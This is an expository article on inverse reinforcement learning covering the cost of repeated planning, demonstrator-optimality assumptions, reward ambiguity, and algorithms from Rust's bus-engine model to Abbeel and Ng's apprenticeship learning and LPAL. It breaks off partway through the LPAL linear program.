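# The cost of repeated planning and the assumption of optimal demonstrators in inverse reinforcement learning

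## Rewards, planning and the inverse problem

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from its behaviour. An observer watches a driver, an animal or a robot act, and looks for a reward function, a numerical score for situations and actions, that would explain the choices. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave three algorithms for it. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes applications that include predicting taxi routes and teaching a remote-controlled helicopter difficult manoeuvres from an expert pilot's flights.

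Inverse reinforcement learning is appealing partly because people can often demonstrate a task even when they can't write down a reward function for it. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remarked that they could drive competently but did not believe they could write down a reward function for driving well, since it would need exact weights for speed, following distance, lane changes and much else.

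IRL has faced two difficulties from early on. Most of its algorithms must repeatedly compute what behaviour a candidate reward would produce, and each computation is itself a planning problem. The algorithms must also assume something about how well the observed agent pursues its reward, and the inferred reward can be wrong where real behaviour departs from that assumption. Both difficulties arise from the forward problem of getting from a reward to behaviour.

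### From a reward to behaviour

The usual setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice. It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a reward function $R$, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$. The transition probabilities, also called the dynamics, give the chance of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action.

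As a small example, suppose an agent moves along a corridor of three cells, A, B and C. It can step left or right, and a step into a wall leaves it where it is. The agent earns a reward of 1 for every step it begins in C and nothing for any other step.

Discounting multiplies a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, so later rewards count for less. At a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its undiscounted value. Discounting also keeps totals finite. If no single reward exceeds 1, the discounted total cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 at the same discount factor.

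A policy $\pi$ is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. Its value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the discounted reward an agent can expect if it starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. Its Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted reward of taking action $a$ in $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. An asterisk marks the values that belong to the best possible policy, and these satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

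$$V^*(s)=\max_{a}\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V^*(s')\bigr]$$

The sum on the right is $Q^*(s,a)$. A state is worth as much as the best action available in it, and an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. Exactly one function $V^*$ solves the equation, although several policies may achieve it (Skalse and Abate, 2024, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). Once an agent has $Q^*$, it only needs to pick an action with the highest $Q^*$ in each state (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026, in the robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*).

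### Value iteration and what it costs

The awkward feature of the Bellman equation is that $V^*$ appears on both sides. Value iteration deals with this by starting from a guess, usually zero everywhere, and improving it. For each state, the algorithm works out the right-hand side for every action, using the current guess in place of $V^*$, and keeps the largest result as the state's new value. One pass through all the states is a sweep. Then it sweeps again. In the corridor, with a discount factor of 0.9, the values develop like this:

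| Sweeps completed | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 1.71 | 2.71 |
| Limit | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

The effect of the reward spreads one cell further with each sweep. The error in C falls from 10 to 9, then 8.1, then 7.29, so each sweep multiplies it by 0.9. In general, a sweep multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. If two guesses differ by at most $d$ in every state, the action values computed from them differ by at most $\gamma d$, and taking the best action in each state cannot increase that difference.

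That rule gives an estimate of the planning computation in an experiment by Abbeel and Ng. They tested their method on a 128 by 128 grid with four compass moves, a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, and used value iteration for planning. Each move had a 30 per cent chance of failing and sending the agent in a random direction. Count one operation as weighting a possible outcome by its probability and adding it to a running total. The grid has 16,384 states, and if each action has about five possible successors (the four neighbouring cells and the cell itself), a sweep takes 16,384 × 4 × 5 operations, or roughly 330,000. The initial guess of zero can be wrong by as much as 100. To reduce the error to 0.001, the algorithm needs enough sweeps $k$ that $100 \times 0.99^k \le 0.001$, which gives about 1,150. Planning for one reward function therefore takes roughly 380 million operations.

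The sweep count is a fairly tight upper bound. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports measurements on random fifty-state processes with rewards between 0 and 1 and no choice of action. Reaching the same error took 81 sweeps at a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, 1,075 at 0.99 and 13,097 at 0.999. The count grows roughly in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)$, the distance ahead at which rewards still matter.

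A program cannot compute its error directly because it does not know $V^*$, but it can measure how much the values changed in the last sweep. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (2013) gives a rule for stopping once the largest change falls below $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/(2\gamma)$. At that point, the policy that takes the action with the highest estimated value in each state is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal. For the grid and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001, the threshold is about five millionths, and the bound on the number of sweeps rises slightly, to around 1,200.

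Value iteration often finds a good policy well before its values are accurate. In the corridor, the values after two sweeps already favour going right from every cell, although the value of C is only 1.9 and will eventually approach 10. Policy iteration, the main alternative, takes advantage of this by alternating between computing the current policy's values and using them to improve the policy. It usually needs far fewer rounds, but each can take on the order of $|A||S|^2+|S|^3$ operations, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning*. For the grid, the $|S|^3$ term alone is 4.4 trillion. A sweep of value iteration takes on the order of $|A||S|^2$ operations in the worst case, but far fewer here because each cell leads to only a handful of others. If every cell could lead to every other, one sweep would take about a billion operations instead of 330,000.

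A modern processor core can do 380 million operations in about a second. But Arora and Doshi stress that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of quantities needed to describe a state. The grid has two coordinates with 128 levels each. Adding two velocity components with 128 levels each gives 268 million states, and the same calculation then takes about 6 trillion operations, even if the number of actions and successors stays the same. An algorithm that tries thirty candidate rewards has to do the calculation thirty times.

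### Running the problem backwards

IRL starts from an MDP with the reward missing. The observer knows the states and actions and, in the classical version, also the dynamics and discount factor. The evidence comes from a demonstrator, the person or system under observation, which many papers call the "expert". It is either the demonstrator's entire policy or, more realistically, a set of trajectories, which record the states the demonstrator visited and the actions taken there. Arora and Doshi define the task as finding the reward that best explains this evidence.

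Why should this require planning at all? For a policy fixed in advance, reward and value have a simple relation. Write $\eta^\pi(s,a,s')$ for the discounted frequency with which $\pi$ makes each transition, a quantity known as the occupancy measure. The expected total reward is then

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a,s'}\eta^\pi(s,a,s')\,R(s,a,s'),$$

which is linear in $R$. The optimal value has no such formula, because changing the reward may change which policy is best, and with it all the frequencies.

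In one step of a corridor demonstration, the demonstrator moved right from B. Under a candidate reward, this step is optimal if $Q^*(B,\text{right})$ is at least as large as $Q^*(B,\text{left})$. But the value of going left depends on the best actions afterwards, and the demonstrator never went there, so the observer has to work it out by planning. On the large grid, a trajectory of a few hundred steps visits at most a few hundred of the 16,384 cells, while the value of each rejected move may depend on cells far from the path.

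The problem is easier when the whole policy is known, because the policy is then fixed and the linear relation holds. Ng and Russell could therefore characterise the full set of rewards that make a given policy optimal and choose among them by linear programming, a standard technique for optimising under linear constraints. No general formula recovers the reward from a few trajectories, so most algorithms search for it. They propose a reward, solve the forward problem for it, compare the resulting behaviour with the demonstrations, adjust the reward and repeat. Planning is thus an inner loop that runs each time the outer loop adjusts the reward. In Arora and Doshi's analysis, planning dominates the running time of each round.

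### What the demonstrator is supposed to be doing

The comparison step relies on an unstated assumption about how the person's actions relate to reward. If someone in the corridor walks left to A and stays there, and they do whatever best serves their goals, then there must be some reward at A. If they reliably confuse left with right, the same walk is evidence that they wanted C. If they wander without regard to reward, it is no evidence of what they want. More footage of the same kind can't show which case is true, because the behaviour is identical in all three. The rule that connects reward with action has to come from something other than the behaviour.

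The demonstrator model is the rule that the observer assumes the demonstrator uses to turn a reward into behaviour. Skalse and Abate, who call it a behavioural model, treat it as a function $f$ that takes a reward and returns a policy. If the true reward is $R^*$ and the demonstrator behaves according to $f$, the observer sees the policy $f(R^*)$ and looks for a reward $R$ with $f(R)=f(R^*)$. If the demonstrator follows some other rule $g$, the observer unknowingly solves $f(R)=g(R^*)$ instead. This mismatch is called misspecification. An algorithm can solve the wrong equation correctly without anything in its output revealing the error.

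The oldest and simplest demonstrator model is the optimality assumption, under which every demonstrated action is the best available under the true reward. In symbols, for every state $s$ and action $a$ in the demonstrations,

$$Q^*(s,a)=\max_{b\in A}Q^*(s,b).$$

A demonstrator may alternate between equally good actions. The condition is slightly stronger than earning the highest possible expected reward. Skalse and Abate note that a policy can earn that maximum while choosing badly in states it never reaches, but their definition of optimality requires a best action in every state. Because $Q^*$ depends on the dynamics and the discount factor, the demonstrator must also act as though they knew how the world responds to their actions and cared about the future exactly as much as the observer supposes.

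Taken literally, the assumption that demonstrators are optimal allows no mistakes. Suppose the corridor gives a reward of 1 for each step begun in C, and the demonstrator goes right from B ninety-nine times and left once. Under the true reward, going right from B is worth 9 and going left is worth 7.29, so the one left turn rules out the true reward. A reward of zero everywhere is still consistent with the demonstrations, because it makes both moves equally good. People do make mistakes, and they act on limited information with limited attention. Most algorithms after the earliest ones relax the condition, often by treating mistakes as random noise, but the weaker condition is still an assumption the observer has to make about the demonstrator.

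### Many rewards for one behaviour

The all-zero reward is consistent with every demonstration in any MDP, not just the corridor, because every policy is optimal when all rewards are zero. This is the extreme case of reward ambiguity, in which many rewards explain the same behaviour equally well. More data does not remove this ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch observe in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that the reward remains undetermined even with perfect information about optimal behaviour.

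Excluding the zero reward leaves plenty of others. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant multiplies every Q-value by the same constant and leaves the best action where it was, so behaviour cannot reveal whether C is worth 1 or 1,000. A less obvious family comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Choose any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, a "potential", to each state, and replace the reward by

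$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

This change is called potential-based shaping. Along a trajectory the extra terms cancel in pairs, since the potential added on entering a state is subtracted, with the matching discount, on leaving it. After $T$ steps only $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. As *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) sets out, the $\gamma^T$ term vanishes over a long horizon if the potential is bounded, and the other term depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, whatever the dynamics. Equivalently, the new $Q^*(s,a)$ equals the old one minus $\Phi(s)$, which shifts the values of all actions in a state equally. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that individual steps around a loop may each earn a positive shaping reward, but no policy can raise its total by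 going round the loop.

The shaped reward can suggest a quite different motive from the original. If the corridor's states A, B and C have potentials of 0, 1 and 2, stepping from A to B earns 0.9, stepping back from B to A earns −1, and a step that stays in C earns 0.8. These numbers suggest that the agent enjoys making progress and dislikes retreat, although the original reward function rewards only C. Both rewards make "always go right" the best policy, so no demonstration by an optimal agent in the corridor can tell them apart. Random noise in the demonstrator's choices does not necessarily help. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that shaping also shifts the Q-values of a common noisy model by $\Phi(s)$, so the relative appeal of the actions in a state does not change.

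Ng, Harada and Russell also showed that any transformation outside these two families may change the optimal policy unless one assumes more about the MDP. That exception matters for IRL because the observer usually sees behaviour in one particular MDP, where the ambiguity is wider. For example, a reward that gives 1 for pressing the "right" button in any state produces the same optimal policy in the corridor as the reward for being in C, though neither rescaling nor shaping turns one into the other. If the buttons are then rewired so that "right" moves the agent left, an agent rewarded for being in C presses the other button and gets there, while an agent rewarded for pressing "right" ends up in A. Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this result for the commonly used demonstrator models. The ambiguity under these models is harmless as long as the learned reward is used only in the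 environment it came from, but the reward is not guaranteed to transfer to a new one.

### Imitating the demonstrator and recovering the reward

How much this matters depends on what the reward is for. If the aim is imitation, the reward is only a means of getting the learner to perform the task about as well as the demonstrator. If the aim is recovery, the result is the reward itself, which is meant to describe what the demonstrator wants.

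Abbeel and Ng aimed at imitation, and their guarantee has exactly that scope. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum $w\cdot\phi(s)$ of known features of a state, such as whether the car has just hit another. The feature expectations $\mu(\pi)$ are the discounted average amounts of each feature that a policy produces, so the policy's expected reward is $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$. If the learner's feature expectations lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's, then

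$$|w\cdot\mu(\pi_{\text{learner}})-w\cdot\mu(\pi_{\text{demonstrator}})|\le\varepsilon$$

for every set of weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. The true weights are among them, whichever they are, so the learner does nearly as well as the demonstrator without anyone having identified the reward. Abbeel and Ng said plainly that their algorithm need not recover it. Nor did the argument require the demonstrator to be optimal. A clumsy demonstrator gets a clumsy copy, and the damage stops about there.

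One of their driving experiments shows that a learned policy can imitate a demonstrator closely even when the learned reward misrepresents what the demonstrator wanted. In a simulator, one of them drove for two minutes in the middle lane, ignoring all other cars and hitting those in the way. The learned policy also kept to the middle lane all the time, and its collision feature averaged 0.054 against the demonstrator's 0.060. The reward behind that policy gave collisions a slightly positive weight of 0.0094. If the reward is read as a description of the driver's wishes, this weight means that the driver slightly preferred to crash, when in fact the driver was ignoring the other cars.

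When IRL is used to recover a person's reward, an error in the demonstrator model leads directly to an error in the inferred reward. In the earlier example, a person walks to A by mistake when they wanted C. A learner that copies the walk repeats the mistake and does as badly as the person did. A learner that assumes the person acted optimally infers that A is desirable. A planner given that reward will then head for A from any starting point, by routes the person never took and more reliably than the person did, so better planning makes the outcome worse. Skalse and Abate make the same distinction between uses of IRL. For imitation, the inferred preferences need not match the demonstrator's real intentions as long as they help the learner, but when the aim is to understand what someone wants, they must match.

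However, imitation is not always the safe choice. Abbeel and Ng noted that blindly following a recorded trajectory would fail on a highway because the traffic is different each time. Arora and Doshi say that a main reason to learn a reward is that it can carry over to changed conditions. A small change in the dynamics may make a policy useless, but a correct reward still applies, and the agent only has to plan again.

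## 1987 to 2004: algorithms that plan anew for every candidate reward

Economists were inferring rewards from sequences of decisions a decade before the problem was called inverse reinforcement learning. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, studied the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, Zurcher decided whether to keep or replace each bus's engine. Operations researchers had long derived the best replacement rule from known costs. Rust called his task the "inverse" problem because he was inferring the costs from Zurcher's decisions.

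### Harold Zurcher's bus engines

In Rust's model, the state is the mileage since the last engine replacement, and the two actions are keeping the engine and replacing it. An engine costs more to run as its mileage rises. Replacing it costs a lump sum and resets the mileage to zero. The reward is the negative of these costs. Its unknown parameters $\theta$ are the replacement cost and the rate at which running costs rise with mileage.

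If Zurcher had been optimal and had considered only mileage, he would have replaced every engine at the same mileage, but his replacements came at anything from about 82,000 to 387,000 miles. Rust accounted for this variation by supposing that Zurcher always took the best action given information missing from the records. For example, a driver might report that a bus was running smoothly, or all the service bays might be full. Each action's reward therefore includes a random "shock" that Zurcher sees and the statistician does not. Adding random errors to the model's predicted choices could also reconcile it with the data, but Rust objected that this is inconsistent, because the model would treat Zurcher as optimising while the statistics would treat him as randomly failing to.

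Rust took the shocks to be independent draws from the type 1 extreme value distribution, which leads to convenient formulas. In the notation used so far, the probability of each action is

$$p_\theta(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q_\theta(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q_\theta(s,b)}},\qquad Q_\theta(s,a)=R_\theta(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\log\sum_b e^{Q_\theta(s',b)}.$$

The second equation closely resembles the Bellman equation, but the logarithm of the sum replaces the maximum because it is the average value of the best option once the shocks are included. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the same two equations define the maximum-entropy model that IRL researchers later adopted.

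Rust's nested fixed-point algorithm has an inner and an outer loop. For the current $\theta$, the inner loop solves the second equation for $Q_\theta$ in every state. The outer loop then computes how probable Zurcher's choices were under $p_\theta$ and changes $\theta$ to make them more probable. Any change in $\theta$ changes $Q_\theta$ everywhere, so the inner loop has to run again.

Rust divided mileage into 90 intervals of 5,000 miles. On an IBM PC, the inner solution took about 60 seconds, and computing the likelihood and its derivatives over some 16,000 monthly observations took another 180. With one state variable, planning therefore took only a quarter of the computing time. Adding a second variable with 90 levels, such as the age of the bus, would give the model 8,100 states. The running time of the general-purpose linear solver Rust timed grows with the cube of the number of states,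 so the 60 seconds would become nearly seventeen months. A third such variable would bring the count to 729,000 states. Solvers that exploit the structure of the problem are much faster (Rust could halve his solution time with one), but with $d$ such variables they must still find $90^d$ values.

Rust assumed that a month's shock has no influence on the next month's shock or mileage. Without that assumption, the shocks would have been additional state variables and added to this burden. His test found no strong evidence against the assumption for the 1975 buses, but rejected it for the newer ones.

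The estimates explained why Zurcher replaced engines on the newer buses some 57,600 miles sooner on average, even though each replacement cost about 25 per cent more. According to the fitted model, he believed that monthly maintenance costs rose by $3.75 for every 5,000 miles on the newer buses and by only $1.70 on the older ones. Rust also showed Zurcher several curves of replacement probability against mileage and asked which best represented his behaviour. Zurcher picked those from the two cost functions that Rust preferred, which gave Rust evidence that was not in the maintenance records.

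Rust could not estimate every quantity from the choices alone. Adding the same constant to the running cost at every mileage does not change any choice, so he set the cost of running a new engine to zero. The choices also determine costs only relative to the size of the shocks, and he needed the company's repair bills to convert them into dollars. Discount factors of 0.98 and 0.999999 fitted almost equally well, and Rust noted that the discount factor cannot be identified from the data at all without prior restrictions on the shape of the cost function.

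### Two ways round the inner loop

The inner loop works out how Zurcher would act in every future state, although the maintenance records already contain a good deal of information about that. Hotz and Miller (1993), in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*, built an estimator on this observation. They proved that if the distribution of the shocks is known, the choice probabilities in a state determine the differences between the values of the actions there. For Rust's shocks the inversion is simple:

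$$Q(s,\text{replace})-Q(s,\text{keep})=\log\frac{p(\text{replace}\mid s)}{p(\text{keep}\mid s)}.$$

If Zurcher replaced 5 per cent of the engines at a given mileage each month, replacing was worth about 2.9 less than keeping, measured on the scale of the shocks. We can also calculate the average unseen shock to an action in the months when he chose it, which is $-\log p$ for an action of probability $p$, or 3.0 for replacing and 0.05 for keeping.

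With these two facts the statistician can value an action without any maximisation. Its value is the sum of rewards and average shocks over possible futures, weighted by the transition probabilities and by the choice probabilities estimated from the data. Because the policy is fixed in advance, value is a simple function of reward, and the statistician can compute the frequencies of future states and actions once rather than for every $\theta$. The lecture notes *Hotz-Miller approach* work through a version for Zurcher's buses, in which the statistician simulates many sequences of mileages and decisions, averages their payoffs, and picks the $\theta$ whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the observed ones.

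The method saves computation but needs more data. It relies on estimates of the choice probabilities in every state that might arise later, and a finite sample has few or no observations of some of those states. Smoothing across similar states fills the gaps but introduces a bias, which Hotz and Miller had to correct. Their method also requires the data to include every state variable that persists over time. A worker's private belief about how well a job suits them violates this condition, because researchers cannot tabulate choices by an unrecorded belief. The nested approach can in principle handle such hidden variables, but doing so takes a lot of computation.

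Long horizons add a further difficulty because the number of possible futures multiplies with every period. In their study of married couples' contraceptive choices, based on a 1975 survey, Hotz and Miller relied on sterilisation being permanent. Where such a final action is always available, the estimator needs choice probabilities only one period ahead. For problems with no final action, *A Simulation Estimator for Dynamic Models of Discrete Choice* (Hotz, Miller and colleagues, 1994) replaces the full tree of futures with simulated paths. The paths depend on the estimated probabilities and not on $\theta$, so the statistician can draw them once and reuse them for every guess of $\theta$. Both versions may still require planning after estimation, because predicting what people would do under changed conditions often means solving the model for the estimated reward. Kang traces IRL methods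 of the 2020s back to these estimators.

Su and Judd (2012), in *Constrained Optimization Approaches to Estimation of Structural Models*, kept Rust's statistical problem but removed the nesting. They treated the values in all $N$ states as unknowns alongside the parameters in $\theta$, and used a general-purpose optimiser to maximise the likelihood subject to the $N$ Bellman equations, which need to hold only at the end of the search. They showed that the two approaches yield the same estimates, and in simulations based on the bus model, their approach was up to three orders of magnitude faster.

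Most of that advantage disappeared when Iskhakov, Lee and colleagues (2015) reran the comparison in *Constrained Optimization Approaches to Estimation of Structural Models: Comment*. They traced it to Su and Judd's use of plain value iteration as the nested algorithm's inner solver. Value iteration slows down as the discount factor approaches 1, and at 0.995 it needed nearly 750,000 sweeps per estimation. Rust, who co-wrote the comment, had originally used a hybrid that begins with a few sweeps and then switches to Newton's method. The hybrid needed about 145 sweeps and 55 Newton steps. Once the nested algorithm used it, both approaches took less than a tenth of a second on 6,000 observations. Constrained optimisation failed to converge in 44 of 1,250 runs at a discount factor of 0.995, and the nested algorithm in none. On larger samples the nested algorithm was faster, with total time growing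 by about 1 second per million observations, compared with 17.5 seconds for constrained optimisation.

Iskhakov and colleagues still recommend the constrained approach for problems of moderate size, because the user doesn't have to program a special solver. But the constrained approach has one unknown and one equation for every state, and the optimiser must hold them all in memory at once. Adding a second variable with 90 levels makes the problem 90 times larger, just as it does for the nested algorithm.

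### Ng and Russell's condition

If there are no shocks and the demonstrator's policy is fully known, the linear program in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* avoids the loop altogether. Let the reward depend only on the state, and write it as a list $R$ with one number per state. Let $P_\pi$ be the table of transition probabilities when the agent follows the observed policy $\pi$, and $P_a$ the table when it takes action $a$ in every state. The value of the policy satisfies $V^\pi=R+\gamma P_\pi V^\pi$, and therefore

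$$V^\pi=(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R.$$

A policy is optimal exactly when no one-step departure from it pays in any state. The immediate reward is the same whichever action the agent takes, so it cancels from the comparison, and only the value of the next state matters. The condition is $P_\pi V^\pi\ge P_aV^\pi$ in every state and for every action. Substituting the formula for $V^\pi$ gives

$$(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\ \ge\ 0\quad\text{for every action } a.$$

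Everything in front of $R$ is known, so these are linear inequalities in the reward. In the three-cell corridor, with a discount factor of 0.9 and the policy "always go right", they come to

$$0.1R_B+0.9R_C\ge R_A,\qquad 1.9R_C\ge R_A+0.9R_B,\qquad R_C\ge R_B.$$

The three inequalities describe every reward that makes going right optimal. The original reward of 1 in C and 0 elsewhere satisfies them, and so does any constant reward, including zero.

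To choose among the solutions, Ng and Russell proposed heuristics that favour rewards under which the observed policy is clearly better than the alternatives. Their linear program maximises

$$\sum_s\ \min_{a\neq\pi(s)}\bigl[(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\bigr]_s\;-\;\lambda\sum_s|R(s)|$$

subject to the inequalities above and a cap on the size of each reward. The first term adds up, over all states, how much the agent would lose by switching to the second-best action. The second term penalises large rewards, which favours explanations with few rewarded states, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

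The corridor is small enough to solve by hand. The three losses add up to $3.8R_C-1.8R_B-2R_A$. With rewards capped at 1 in absolute value and $\lambda$ between 2 and 3.8, the best solution assigns 1 to C and zero elsewhere, which is the true reward. With $\lambda$ below 1.8, the solution also assigns −1 to both A and B, and with $\lambda$ above 3.8, it is zero everywhere. The walk to the right is the same in every case, so it can't be used to determine which $\lambda$ is correct.

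When the policy and the dynamics are both known, one linear program is enough, and there is no forward problem to solve. On the 128 by 128 grid, with three rejected actions in each of 16,384 states, the program still has 49,152 inequalities, and inverting the matrix by a general method takes trillions of operations. But the matrix is inverted only once, because the policy does not change with the candidate reward.

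The inequalities require the demonstrator's policy in every state, which a handful of trajectories does not supply. Ng and Russell's third algorithm handles this more realistic case by comparing whole policies. If the demonstrator is optimal, their average return under the true reward is at least as high as that of any other policy. The grid has $4^{16{,}384}$ deterministic policies, far too many to list, so the algorithm builds a short list of policies to compare with the demonstrator's. It starts with a random policy and looks for a reward under which the demonstrator's average return exceeds that of every policy on the list by a wide margin. It then plans for that reward, adds the resulting optimal policy to the list, and repeats. Rust's algorithm also had planning as its inner loop, but used it to compute choice probabilities.

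### Abbeel and Ng's algorithm

Four years later, Abbeel and Ng turned this scheme into an algorithm with a guarantee. The reward is again a weighted sum $w\cdot\phi(s)$ of $k$ known features, each between 0 and 1. The algorithm searches for a policy whose feature expectations match the demonstrator's, as follows.

1. Average the discounted features along the demonstrator's trajectories to estimate the demonstrator's feature expectations $\mu_E$. Pick any starting policy $\pi_0$ and compute its feature expectations $\mu(\pi_0)$.
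2. Margin step: find the weights $w$, of length at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the largest margin $t$.
3. If $t$ is at most $\varepsilon$, stop.
4. Planning step: compute the optimal policy for the reward $w\cdot\phi(s)$.
5. Compute the feature expectations of this new policy, add it to the list, and go back to step 2.

Written out, the margin step is

$$\max_{t,\;\|w\|_2\le 1}\ t\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\cdot\mu_E\ \ge\ w\cdot\mu(\pi_j)+t\ \text{ for every policy }\pi_j\text{ on the list.}$$

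Geometrically, each policy is a point in a space with one axis per feature, and the margin step finds the direction that best separates the demonstrator's point from all the others. A support vector machine, a standard classification method, solves the same problem. The planning step then finds the policy whose point lies farthest in that direction. A simpler "projection" version does not need the optimiser. It keeps a single point $\bar\mu$, the best approximation to $\mu_E$ so far, and uses $w=\mu_E-\bar\mu$ as the reward weights. After planning, it moves $\bar\mu$ to the point closest to $\mu_E$ on the line from $\bar\mu$ to the new policy's point.

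Suppose the features in the corridor record which cell the agent is in, and every trajectory starts in A. A demonstrator who always goes right has feature expectations of 1, 0.9 and 8.1 for the three cells. A starting policy that always goes left has feature expectations of 10, 0 and 0. Subtracting these from the demonstrator's gives the first reward weights, −9, 0.9 and 8.1. The best policy for that reward always goes right. This matches the demonstrator exactly, so the algorithm stops after planning once.

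The algorithm returns its whole list of policies. Abbeel and Ng suggest that a person examine them and choose one, as they did in their driving experiments. Alternatively, one can find the weighted average of the policies' points that lies closest to $\mu_E$. The learner can achieve this average by picking one policy at random at the start of each run, using the weights as probabilities, and following it to the end.

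Because the algorithm can mix policies, its guarantee doesn't depend on the demonstrator being optimal. An optimal demonstrator's feature expectations lie on the outer edge of the region that policies can reach. A suboptimal demonstrator's may lie inside it, at a point that the optimal policy for a single reward might never reach, but a mixture of policies can reach any point in the region. Suppose the corridor demonstrator goes right on half of the trajectories and stays in A on the other half. Their feature expectations are midway between those of the two pure policies. Starting from "always left" again, the algorithm plans once, finds "always right", and returns an equal mixture of the two, which reproduces the demonstrator's feature expectations exactly.

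The corridor also shows why Abbeel and Ng explicitly do not claim to recover the true reward. The weights for the half-hearted demonstrator are −4.5, 0.45 and 4.05, exactly half the weights for the demonstrator who always goes right. Both sets therefore describe the same preferences, a strong dislike of A and a strong liking for C, even though the half-hearted demonstrator spent more than half their discounted time in A. In the projection version, the weights are the remaining error, so they point towards whatever the learner has not yet matched. They keep changing direction as the match improves, and they need not converge to the demonstrator's preferences.

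The guarantee depends on the choice of features. If a weighted sum of them only approximates the true reward, the learner can fall further behind the demonstrator, by an amount proportional to the largest error in the approximation.

### The bound and the experiment

The number of rounds decides the cost, since each round contains a full planning problem. Abbeel and Ng proved that both versions of their algorithm stop after at most

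$$n=O\!\left(\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\right)$$

rounds. The proof shows that each round shrinks the distance to $\mu_E$ by at least a certain factor, and that the factor is very close to 1 when $\varepsilon$ is small. It also supplies explicit constants, so one can evaluate the bound for their gridworld.

That experiment used the same 128 by 128 grid as the previous section's estimate of the computation needed for planning. Abbeel and Ng divided it into 64 square regions of 16 by 16 cells, with one feature per region. Each region had a one-in-ten chance of carrying a positive reward, and the demonstrator followed the optimal policy. They multiplied the feature expectations by $1-\gamma$ so that each lay between 0 and 1, and plotted the distance to the demonstrator over 30 rounds on a scale from 0 to 0.04. Averaged over 40 runs, the distance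 fell at similar rates for the two versions, with the projection version slightly ahead.

For a rescaled distance of 0.01, the bound is about 8.6 million rounds. At roughly a second of planning per round, 30 rounds take half a minute and 8.6 million take more than three months. Part of the gap arises because the proof allows all 64 features to be fully active at once, whereas an agent on the grid is in exactly one region at a time. Adding that restriction to the same argument lowers the bound to about 200,000. The rest arises because the bound covers the worst decision process and the least helpful sequence of policies, neither of which occurred in the experiment. The theorem establishes that the loop ends and that the number of rounds does not depend directly on the number of states, but its bound is nearly useless for predicting running time.

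A second theorem bounds the number of demonstrations needed, and this bound is just as loose. For the same grid and accuracy, with half of the allowed error assigned to sampling and 95 per cent confidence, the bound is about 10 million trajectories. In the experiment, the learner came close to the demonstrator's performance with only a few.

The method needed far fewer demonstrations than methods that copied actions directly. One of the copying methods repeated the demonstrator's action in any cell where the data included one and moved at random elsewhere, so it needed demonstrations covering most of the grid before it did well. Two others used a single rule for each region and never reached the demonstrator's level, however much data they had, because the best action varies within a region. The learned reward also covers unvisited cells, so planning can choose actions there. In this experiment,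 repeated planning reduced the number of demonstrations needed, although the comparison favoured the method because its features matched the regions that defined the true reward and it was given the dynamics.

### Replacing the loop with one linear program

Abbeel and Ng ended their paper by mentioning an alternative that would work directly with the frequencies of states and actions, but they thought exact solutions were feasible only for small problems. *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) carried out a version of this idea. It built on MWAL, an earlier algorithm by Syed and Schapire that still plans in every round but needs a number of rounds that grows only with $\log k$, where $k$ is the number of features. MWAL assumes that the unknown reward weights are positive and sum to 1, so more of a feature never lowers the reward. It looks for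 the policy whose smallest advantage over the demonstrator, across the features, is as large as possible. Since the true reward is a weighted average of the features, the policy's advantage under the true reward is at least as large as this smallest advantage.

The new method, LPAL, finds such a policy in a single step. Its unknowns are the guaranteed advantage $B$ and the policy's occupancy measure, written $x(s,a)$ for each state-action pair. The program is to maximise $B$ subject to

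$$B\le\sum_{s,a}\phi_i(s,a)\,x(s,a)-\mu_{E,i}\quad\text{for each feature } i,$$

$$\sum_a x(s,a)=\alpha(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,x(s',a')\quad\text{for each state } s,\qquad x(s,a)\ge 0,$$

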